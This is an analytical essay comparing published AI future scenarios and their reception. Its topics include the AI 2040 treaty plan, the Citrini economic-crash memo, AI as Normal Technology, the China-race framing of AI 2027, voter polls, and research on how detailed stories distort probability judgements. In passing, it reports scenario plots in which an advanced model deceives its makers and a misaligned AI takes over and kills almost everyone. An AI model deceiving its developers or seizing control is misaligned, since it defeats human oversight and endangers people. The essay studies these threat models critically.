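Most of the early reviewers already followed AI closely, and many admired the detail without accepting the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, recommended the scenario in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* but said he was not endorsing it. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence called the scenario essentially an arms control deal, an old and simple idea that the team had tried to turn into a working plan.

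The sharpest objections are political. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead. Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept America's lead as containment. This objection addresses the weakest part of the story, because the team required China to act in its own interest but did not hold America to the same test.

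One reader of the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues noticed another gap. The story assumes that by 2028 American politicians will see AI as a race to superintelligence that is inseparable from relations with China. The reader asked why the government wouldn't then take over the AI companies, since it has legal powers it could use and the companies are unpopular.

The first half of that assumption looks less far-fetched than it did in July. By mid-September, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). A week later, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues predicted in *AI Safety* (2026) that the meeting would produce little agreement. The two leaders met in Washington on 25 September. In November, Liu and Widder reported in *The 'AI Arms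 Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that the leaders were expected to continue discussing AI at a summit in Shenzhen. The two countries are still a long way from having inspectors in each other's data centres.

Other critics doubted that people would stay in control during the pause. One, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, wrote that a million digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would be "an apocalyptic event" under any regulation. The team sees more of the risk in politics. It gives a secret project about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by then. The risk that the deal fails is also why the team doesn't propose stopping AI altogether. A reader's *Executive summary* explains that treaties don't last forever, so the team would rather reach superintelligence under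 good conditions than have a stricter ban collapse into a chaotic race. People who expect a treaty to last, or who are more pessimistic about alignment, have reason to prefer a longer shutdown, which the team calls Plan S.

The ending drew less criticism than one might expect. A reviewer pointed out in *Plan A by AI 2040* that the long-term goal is to hand control to AIs, and that the writers imply this will go well but avoid claiming it would be wise. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who the scenario was for, since much of it seemed too "out there" for politicians. The commenter was guessing how politicians would react, and evidence from actual non-specialist readers would be worth more.

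### When the AI works and the economy fails

In February 2026, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026), a scenario that explores what would happen if AI did as well as optimists expect and its success caused a crisis. Nobody loses control of an AI in it, and no rival country wins. James van Geelen, who runs Citrini, and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as a client memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a crash. The preface, as reproduced in OODA Loop's article of the same name, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

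The causal chain has these steps:

1. AI agents become good enough to replace large numbers of office workers, and companies lay them off to save money.
2. Agents also remove what the memo calls friction. Many businesses earn their money by handling tasks that customers find tedious. Travel booking sites fail early, followed by financial advice, tax preparation and routine legal work.
3. Well-paid professionals move into gig work, which pushes down wages there too.
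4. Output keeps rising in the official statistics, but the income goes to the owners of AI companies and doesn't return to the shops. The memo calls this "Ghost GDP".
5. Households spend less, so companies cut costs by buying more AI, which starts the cycle again.
6. Former high earners struggle with their mortgages, and software companies default on their loans. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index falls 38% from its peak.

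The threat in this scenario is a technology that does what its buyers want. Thousands of companies each make the key decision for a sensible reason. The story ends in the crash, but the memo then returns to February 2026 and says readers still have time to prepare.

The memo spread quickly, reportedly drawing more than 20 million views on X. Shares in technology and financial companies fell after it came out on Sunday, 22 February. According to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), a "self-published work of fiction" may have partly caused that week's fall in the market, which would be a first. The hedged wording is justified because the main evidence is timing, and investors had already gone through a year of AI sell-offs over cheap Chinese competition and a possible bubble. Nervous investors might have sold that week anyway, or the memo could have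 given them a common reason to sell at the same time.

A better test would compare the kinds of company the memo describes as casualties with equally AI-exposed companies it leaves out. If shares in the first group fell much further in the hours after the memo spread, the memo probably affected prices. Even then, the fall would show only that some investors sold. Some may have believed the story, while others may have sold because they expected everyone else to believe it.

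The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days that the essay ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The Economist and the Financial Times also criticised the economics. The fourth step is the weakest. In national accounts, every sale is also somebody's income, so output cannot grow year after year without anyone buying it. If an AI prepares tax returns for a tenth of an accountant's fee, the accountant loses income, but the clients have more money to spend elsewhere, and the AI company and its suppliers earn more. Total demand collapses only if the winners save most of their gains instead of spending or investing them, and governments and central banks let it happen.

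Workers can still fare badly for a generation without a crash in total demand. In Britain during the early industrial revolution, output per worker rose for decades while real wages barely moved, a period economic historians call Engels' pause.

AI 2040 has far more job loss than the other scenario but no slump. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work, but the government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Because people still have an income, unemployment doesn't lead to disaster as it does in the other scenario, and the story remains hopeful.

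### Risk without a turning point

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published twelve days after *AI 2027*, rejects the other four texts' shared premise that AI will transform society within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually, as companies built products and people reorganised their work around them. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, in both hopeful and frightening visions. Their thesis combines a description of today's AI, a prediction and a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* try to keep prediction and recommendation apart.

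This essay attributes harm to many uses of ordinary systems instead of telling a story with a beginning and a climax. Its remedy is resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks whose source it can't foresee. In a review on Jotwell, a law professor notes that the argument still allows for laws against the harms of current AI, such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

The essay also adds overreaction as a danger, which the other texts do not mention. According to a critic's summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. On that view, the treaty that AI 2040 presents as a happy outcome would be harmful. The same critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about jobs in 2035, but that they should be asking whether AI might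 change human life more than any earlier technology. A forecast of the most likely path can't answer that question, because even a small chance of an extreme outcome might justify precautions.

### What comes from belief and what comes from storytelling

| Text | Threat | Decision that matters | Who makes it | Remedy shown | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | China gets ahead; AI may also escape control | Whether to secure the labs and start a national project | US government | Security, alignment research and an American lead | Open |
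| The Sable story | The AI | Whether to keep building stronger models | AI companies | None inside the story | Extinction |
| AI 2040 | Loss of control, then concentrated power | Whether to slow down together | US and Chinese leaders | Verified treaty | Aligned superintelligence |
| The Citrini memo | AI that works well and replaces workers | Whether to replace staff | Thousands of companies | Early preparation by the reader | Economic crash |
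| *AI as Normal Technology* | Everyday harms and drastic policy | Many small choices | Governments and institutions | Resilience | None |

Some of these differences come from the authors' beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor could not sincerely write AI 2027, because they don't expect AI to speed up its own development so dramatically. Aschenbrenner agrees with AI 2027 about the speed, but much of his disagreement with it is about how useful a lead would be. He wants America to stay in front. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to give up what lead it has for the sake of safety. If they are right, beating China does little to solve the control problem, and a treaty becomes more attractive even if it is unlikely.

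Comparing AI 2027 with AI 2040 comes closer to isolating the effect of storytelling. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean worked on both, and they feared the same two outcomes, extinction and concentrated power. But China is a competitor in AI 2027 and a partner in AI 2040. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because AI 2040 had other co-authors as well and the team had another year of evidence. Still, most of the change came from the decision to write AI 2040 about what should happen instead of what probably would. Someone who read only one scenario could get a very different idea of the team's view of China than someone who read only the other.

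Government planners often use several scenarios instead of one. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties to produce five contrasting futures. Officials can test a policy against all five, but they have to decide for themselves which danger to prioritize.

Stories about AI will tend to come from people who expect sudden change, whether or not they are right. A forecast in which everything depends on a few months in 2027 already has a climax, a small cast and a decision, while a writer who expects decades of adjustment would have to invent a crisis that contradicts their own argument.

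## Does the race with China crowd out the safety message?

The blogger SE Gyges argued in 2025 that people generally read AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China rather than unsafe AI, whatever its team intended. If that is true, the scenario may undermine its own safety message, because a reader whose main fear is losing to China has a reason to oppose slowing down. Gyges also thinks the story serves OpenAI's interests, but the argument about China doesn't depend on that claim.

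### How safety and winning could merge

The argument has four steps:

1. The rivalry with China drives the plot and fills most of the text.
2. Chinese AI is always misaligned in the story, and only American AI can turn out aligned.
3. Making AI safe and making sure America wins therefore become the same goal.
4. Only readers who already care a great deal about AI safety will come away thinking that safety is the point.

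More of the main story's paragraphs deal with alignment than with China, so Gyges is wrong about the amount of text. But Gyges has a point about the plot, because most of the action involves China. Gyges suspects that the thriller material grew when one of the co-authors rewrote the drafts to make them more entertaining. That is a guess, and the wargames behind the story may explain the material just as well, since somebody had to play China in them.

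Gyges is right that no Chinese AI ends up aligned. But the two endings cover only half of the possible outcomes:

| Who is ahead | The leader's AI is aligned | The leader's AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Slowdown ending: people survive, under a world government that America controls | Race ending: the AI kills almost everyone |
| China | Not in the story | Not in the story |

In AI 2027, America stays ahead in both endings, which differ in whether OpenBrain stops to fix its AI, so winning the race is not enough. A commenter who defended the scenario against Gyges made this point by asking readers to imagine the countries swapped. If China slowed down and aligned its AI while America raced ahead with a misaligned one, the commenter argued, the American AI would either destroy the world or sell it to the Chinese government. On this reading, DeepCent's AI is misaligned because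 DeepCent never slows down, not because the company is Chinese.

The empty bottom row still matters, because readers of AI 2027 have to imagine for themselves what happens if China wins the race. Those who have heard for years that China must not win will imagine something terrible. To them, an American victory will look necessary for a good ending, even though the race ending shows that it isn't sufficient. Gyges overstates how completely the two goals merge, but the team's choice of endings does make them overlap.

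The commenter could not see how to rewrite the scenario to make its point unmistakable. One suggestion was a story in which the villains care more about alignment than the heroes do, and win if the heroes race.

### What JD Vance said

Gyges bases the claim about readers mainly on one reader, US Vice President JD Vance. New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Vance in May 2025, while both were in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass, according to Catholic World Report's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025).

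Pethokoukis (2025) reproduces Vance's brief remarks about AI 2027 in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*. Vance had been listing things AI might soon do, such as ending cybersecurity, making bank accounts unsafe and disrupting communications from space. "I'm worried about this stuff," he said, and added that he had read the paper by a recent guest on Douthat's podcast, meaning Kokotajlo.

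Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He set aside what he called "the ultimate Skynet scenario", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and began to bring up "the arms race component". Vance said he didn't know. If America paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" If China didn't, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

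Gyges considered this a complete failure, because the White House's point man on AI had read the scenario and still thought a pause might let China win the race.

Another commenter thought the same words showed remarkable success. This commenter argued that Washington has approached every new technology for more than a decade by asking how to beat China, so a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause outright must have understood something about loss of control. The commenter also thought it reasonable for him to ask whether China would pause too. Gyges disagreed, replying that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, they will reject the pause every time, so someone who wanted to turn them against regulation would offer them that choice.

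Vance's answer can't settle the dispute because nobody asked him what AI 2027 was about, so we don't know what he took from it. The worries he listed just before he mentioned the paper were about hacking and sabotage, not about losing to China. Douthat brought up the arms race when he asked about a pause, though he was referring to things Vance had already described. Vance had also thought in these terms before AI 2027 came out. In a February 2025 speech at an AI summit in Paris, he promoted American leadership in what WORLD's *An America First agenda for AI?* calls the global AI arms race.

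The interview shows that someone can read AI 2027 and still see a pause largely in terms of China. Nobody had asked him the same interview question before he read the scenario, so we can't tell whether it led him to that view or made him more open to a pause, as its defenders hope.

Vance's question is also a fair response to the plot. The committee members who want to keep using Agent-4 make much the same argument, and in the slowdown ending DeepCent keeps going while OpenBrain stops. AI 2027 offers no way to ensure that China would pause too. The team worked out an answer only in AI 2040, where inspectors check what each side is doing.

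James Pethokoukis, who published the exchange in his newsletter, calls himself pro-growth, opposes a preemptive pause and wants American companies to keep pushing forward. He saw the turning point as the discovery that the most advanced model was deceiving its makers, and he described both endings without mentioning China. By Gyges's argument, a reader with his views should have come away with a story about China. Pethokoukis thought a slowdown would be hard to achieve because of the economic and security incentives to keep racing, and he wanted the powers developing AI to start talking to each other as soon as possible.

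He is also only one reader, and he writes about technology for a living. But his example refutes the claim that only people committed to AI safety see safety as the point. It also shows that a reader can understand the safety message and still reject slowing down, so a politician's view of a pause is a poor measure of what they understood.

### The race before AI 2027

American talk of an AI race with China began in earnest in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, China's government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head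 of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

The rivalry extended beyond AI. According to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, great-power competition became the organising principle of American foreign policy during Donald Trump's first presidency, and people compared relations with China to the Cold War almost daily. By December 2019 the idea of an AI arms race was familiar enough that *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) argued against it and recommended a mixture of competition and cooperation.

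In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned that America was not ready for China's progress and called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT came out the following month, some officials came to believe that advanced AI was close and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. AI 2027 depicts this race, which Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* had already described in 2024.

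People have used the race to argue for different policies. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping American chips from China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology and thought it better for Chinese AI to use American chips than for China to develop its own.

Opponents of safety rules have also regularly cited the race. In 2024 California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats arguing against regulation as the main political use of the arms race story in the United States. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, "not saddle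 AI developers with European-style regulations".

Transformer's article argues that the technology industry has exaggerated the race, and it discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded some of the research organisations in the story. But the dates are a matter of record, and they support the commenter who said that AI 2027 did not invent the competition frame, which many of its readers already had.

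A scenario could still strengthen a frame that it didn't create. The show notes for the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* mention AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that "hyperstition the race", meaning they help cause it by describing it. This could happen even if every American reader understood the safety message, because people in China also read American scenarios and policy papers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold.

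Transformer offers some reason to think that China has been pursuing a different goal from the US. China's most comprehensive AI plan concentrates on spreading useful applications through the economy and does not mention superintelligence. There is also one anecdote about the effect of American rhetoric, from Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy. She was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published an action plan that begins by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the opening made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But that language came from the US government, and nobody has traced a comparable effect to AI 2027.

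### Does talk of a race make people less cautious?

Gyges's argument matters for policy only if a competition frame makes people less willing to be careful. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial intelligence*, came close to testing this in a survey of 2,000 American adults. As their chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* explains, they told everyone that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group then went straight to the questions. Each of the others first read one of three short news articles:

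- America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could make a catastrophic war more likely, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of everyone.

People then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

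On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (-0.05), so many people evidently did not see racing and cooperating as opposites. The article about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect on either answer. Only the Musk article did, by reducing support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe put the reduction at 27% in the chapter but call it slight in their summary. People who read the Musk article were also more likely to treat the two policies as alternatives.

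This result is weak evidence against a simple version of Gyges's premise. A direct appeal to beat China did not make people more hawkish, but even the comparison group had just read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment could measure the effect of adding an appeal to the race story but not the effect of the story itself. It was also about weapons and war rather than loss of control, and each article was far shorter than AI 2027.

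A later experiment did use a story, but it had only 42 participants, all from a Telegram channel for LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss risks from AI. About half of them first imagined being the US president. In the story, China's AI has begun to improve itself rapidly, and China intends to give it control of the military within days or weeks. The president's advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. Of the participants in this group, 38%, or about eight people, ordered the strike.

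Everyone then estimated the chance that the United States and China would cooperate in four ways within the next 100 years. The table gives the average estimates:

| Form of cooperation | Without the story | After the story |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI labs and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause by both countries | 13% | 19% |
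| Moving most AI research into a joint, monitored project | 13% | 20% |

People who read the crisis story thought all four were more likely. If the story had no effect, a combined difference this large would turn up about one time in 25. This is weak evidence, and the participants already knew far more about AI risk than most readers of AI 2027. They also estimated how likely cooperation was, not whether they wanted it. A reader could conclude that a crisis would frighten both governments into a treaty and still want America to stay ahead until then. The result is some evidence against the idea that a story about a dangerous rival must make cooperation seem hopeless, but at most it justifies repeating the experiment with a few thousand members of the public.

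### Choosing between safety and the lead

Polls show how people choose when told that AI safety might mean America loses its lead. Fox News put this trade-off to registered voters in December 2025 (Balara, 2025), and Change Research put it to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, as reported in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Gallup asked about safety and speed without mentioning China. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between policies after seeing arguments against regulation. The result was less one-sided in Politico's September 2026 poll, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026).

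| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News (Balara) | Careful development, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
| Gallup | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for rules |
| Change Research (Swartz) | Stricter regulation, even if the lead might pass to China | Majority for regulation |
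| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% for standards |
| AI Policy Institute | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63% to 17% for the ban |
| Politico (Goddard) | Whether it is acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |

Sponsors can influence a poll through its wording, and the AI Policy Institute campaigns on AI safety. In another poll, commissioned by an artists' coalition, guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, leaned the other way, if at all. The group is linked to Eric Schmidt, whose commission had warned about China in 2021. Even so, 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats in the Gallup poll wanted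 to keep the rules.

Mentioning China seems to make little difference to whether people favor caution. Fox News's poll named China as the reason for speed and Gallup's did not, yet about 80% chose caution in both. The comparison is rough because the samples and the rest of the wording differed. A proper test would ask two random halves of one sample the same question and mention China to only one half.

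Politico's respondents were divided even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. One likely explanation is that they were judging a slowdown, while most other polls were about rules. People can easily imagine companies following safety rules and staying ahead, as carmakers do with crash tests, but slowing down and perhaps falling behind sounds like a sacrifice. The AI Policy Institute's respondents did prefer even a temporary ban to no regulation, but no regulation was an unusually unattractive alternative. Given a choice between a ban and mandatory standards, they preferred the standards by 66% to 21%.

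Scott Alexander also distinguishes rules from a slowdown in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He accepts the competition framing for the sake of argument and estimates what safety laws would cost. The main American bills at the time required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks. Alexander estimates that this would add about 1% to the cost of training a leading model, and allows another 1% for later demands such as outside audits. If America has ten times as much computing power as China, these costs together would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times, while selling China advanced chips could reduce it to about two times.

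If he is even roughly right, voters who choose safety rules over the lead give up almost nothing. His figures don't cover a pause by one country, which is what Douthat asked Vance about. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is two months ahead when the committee votes, so pausing alone for two months would erase its lead.

Americans care about leading in AI, but they can value safety too. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it important (54% to 34%). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes another poll, in which eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*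 (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at least 70% of voters in those states supported safety measures and put them ahead of winning the race.

The largest study of the trade-off covered seven countries and did not mention a race. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. Each proposal combined three features at random: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether it was national or international. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure how much each one influenced the choice.

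People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety ahead of innovation, roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China the effect was in the same direction but too small to rule out chance. On average, people also preferred international to national regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national rules. Americans and Chinese, whose governments would have to agree on a joint slowdown, were therefore among the least enthusiastic about regulating AI internationally.

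The results for different social groups offer some support for Gyges. Lundgren and Tallberg compared an elite group, with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with everyone else. The elite also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, even after the researchers allowed for sex, education and age. Familiarity with products such as ChatGPT is different from knowing about misalignment, and the elite group is much broader than politicians. But politicians and their advisers probably have more in common with these groups than with the average voter, so framing AI as a competition could strongly influence them even though most of the public puts safety first.

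## How a detailed story changes judgements of likelihood

The way a scenario is told can change how likely its dangers seem to readers. Each event a writer adds lowers the probability of the whole story, but a well-chosen event makes the story feel more probable. Psychologists have studied this mismatch since the 1970s, mostly with short texts unrelated to AI.

### The arithmetic of a plot

The rule that makes long stories improbable is one of the simplest in probability theory:

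P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. For example, Chinese spies might steal an American company's best model, and the US president might retaliate. Every future with both events includes the theft, but in some futures the theft happens and the president does not retaliate.

To find the chance of a longer chain, multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Here each step has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have:

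| Steps in the plot | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

A reader who checks this plot one step at a time will find every step likely, yet the whole plot has only about a one in ten chance of happening. Even if each of ten steps had a 90% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all ten happening would be only about 35%.

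Critics can misuse this arithmetic to argue that a scenario's ending is unlikely. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, so it almost certainly won't come true in full, as Kokotajlo admits. But a misaligned AI could still take over even if China stole nothing or nobody caught the AI first. The 11% is the chance of one path, and the chance of the ending is the total for every path that leads there. Someone who thinks the ending is unlikely needs to challenge something most of the paths share, such as AI greatly speeding up AI research.

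### Linda and the diplomats

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule that two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of them (85%) chose the second option, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy.

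Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To check, the researchers had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives people no reason to read "bank teller" that way. Still, 82% of that group rated the longer statement as more likely. Another group chose which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, and 56% picked the longer one. Graduate students who had taken several statistics courses did better on the rating scale, but 36% still made the mistake.

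Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge how well a description fits instead of how probable it is. Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller, so "feminist bank teller" seems to fit her better than "bank teller" alone. When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. A detail therefore has to match an impression the reader already has to make a description seem more likely.

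In a plot, the match is usually between a cause and its effect. Asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students wrongly thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the age described a second, unrelated man. A motive can have the same effect. Students ranked a suspect as more likely to have killed an employee to stop him talking to the police than to have killed an employee. In problems of this kind, a motive tended to have this effect if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely and hadn't already occurred to people.

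AI 2027 gives readers many causes of this kind. For example, few non-specialists will have thought that a company might keep using an AI it distrusts because its rival is two months behind, but the idea makes sense as soon as they read it.

The same researchers also tested forecasts. They asked 245 students about the flood in the table below, and asked 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul about the other two events. Most of the people at the conference were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one version of a question.

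| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

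Each of these experts saw only one version, so they weren't contradicting themselves. Similarly, readers of a published scenario see the outcome together with its causes and have no plain version to compare it with.

Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled the experts' estimate, but only from about one in 700 to one in 200. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their questions to produce the mistake, so the results don't show how often people make it in everyday life. Small changes in wording can prevent many of these mistakes. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students made the mistake when they estimated percentages of the men surveyed. This fell to 25% when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

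Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main tool for estimating probabilities. One reason is that a plan succeeds through a single series of likely steps but can fail in many ways, each unlikely, so success makes a better story. Fast AI progress likewise makes a better story than slow progress, because dozens of different things could cause a delay and none of them is an obvious plot.

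### Imagining an outcome and listing its causes

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even without any argument for it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 students were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record.

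Some students also had to explain why the imagined outcome happened, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine it. If so, AI 2027 could make a takeover seem more likely even to readers who skip its research. The football result suggests that the effect may not extend to every related prediction. Imagining something can also affect behaviour, as homeowners who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe.

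Another way to make an outcome seem likelier is to divide it into parts. Most people would give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Tversky and Derek Koehler built a theory around this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). According to them, people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. They weigh the support for one description, s(A), against the support for its alternative, s(B):

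judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, the theory's term for spelling out its parts, generally increases the description's support. In a made-up example, a reader gives "people lose control of AI" a support of 2 and "people keep control" a support of 8.

| What the reader has just read | Support for losing control | Support for keeping control | Judged chance of losing control |
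|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| A story that spells out how people lose control | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| A story that spells out how people keep it | 2 | 14 | 13% |

A detailed story makes the events it describes seem more likely and the alternatives less likely, although the reader may have learned no new facts. Kahn, the RAND analyst who made scenarios famous, conceded that a scenario may do little for the possibilities it leaves out. Support theory predicts the worse result that the scenario makes those possibilities seem less likely.

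*AI 2027* describes rapid progress month by month and leaves most of its discussion of slower progress to boxes and supplements. A reader called Yitzi wrote a story about slower progress, *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the most dramatic advances until the next decade. In a post on reactions to *AI 2027*, its team agreed that this could happen. If support theory is right, someone who reads both stories should be less swayed by either than someone who reads only one.

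The formula is only approximate. It implies that people's estimates for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) found totals both above and below that.

### Experts whose estimates added up to 158%

If unpacking one possibility makes it seem likelier, unpacking all of them could make them all seem likelier, even though they can't all be. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found this effect in experts. While collecting political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years, he tested the exercises that scenario consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. The economist Bryan Caplan describes the results on Econlib (2006).

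Tetlock's experts considered whether Canada would break up and what would happen to Japan's economy. At first, their estimates for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Then they worked through more detailed possibilities. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the ones for Canada combined separatist election wins with referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. Afterwards, the estimates for Canada added up to 158% on average. If an expert had inflated every estimate equally, one that should have been 20% would have been about 32%.

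The exercise most harmed the judgement of people who were usually the better forecasters. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. The foxes' probability estimates added up to 209%. Collins explains that making people adjust their answers to total 100% didn't solve the problem, because the foxes were still no more accurate than the hedgehogs. Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the subject were the worst affected, while hedgehogs avoided the problem by dismissing odd hypotheticals.

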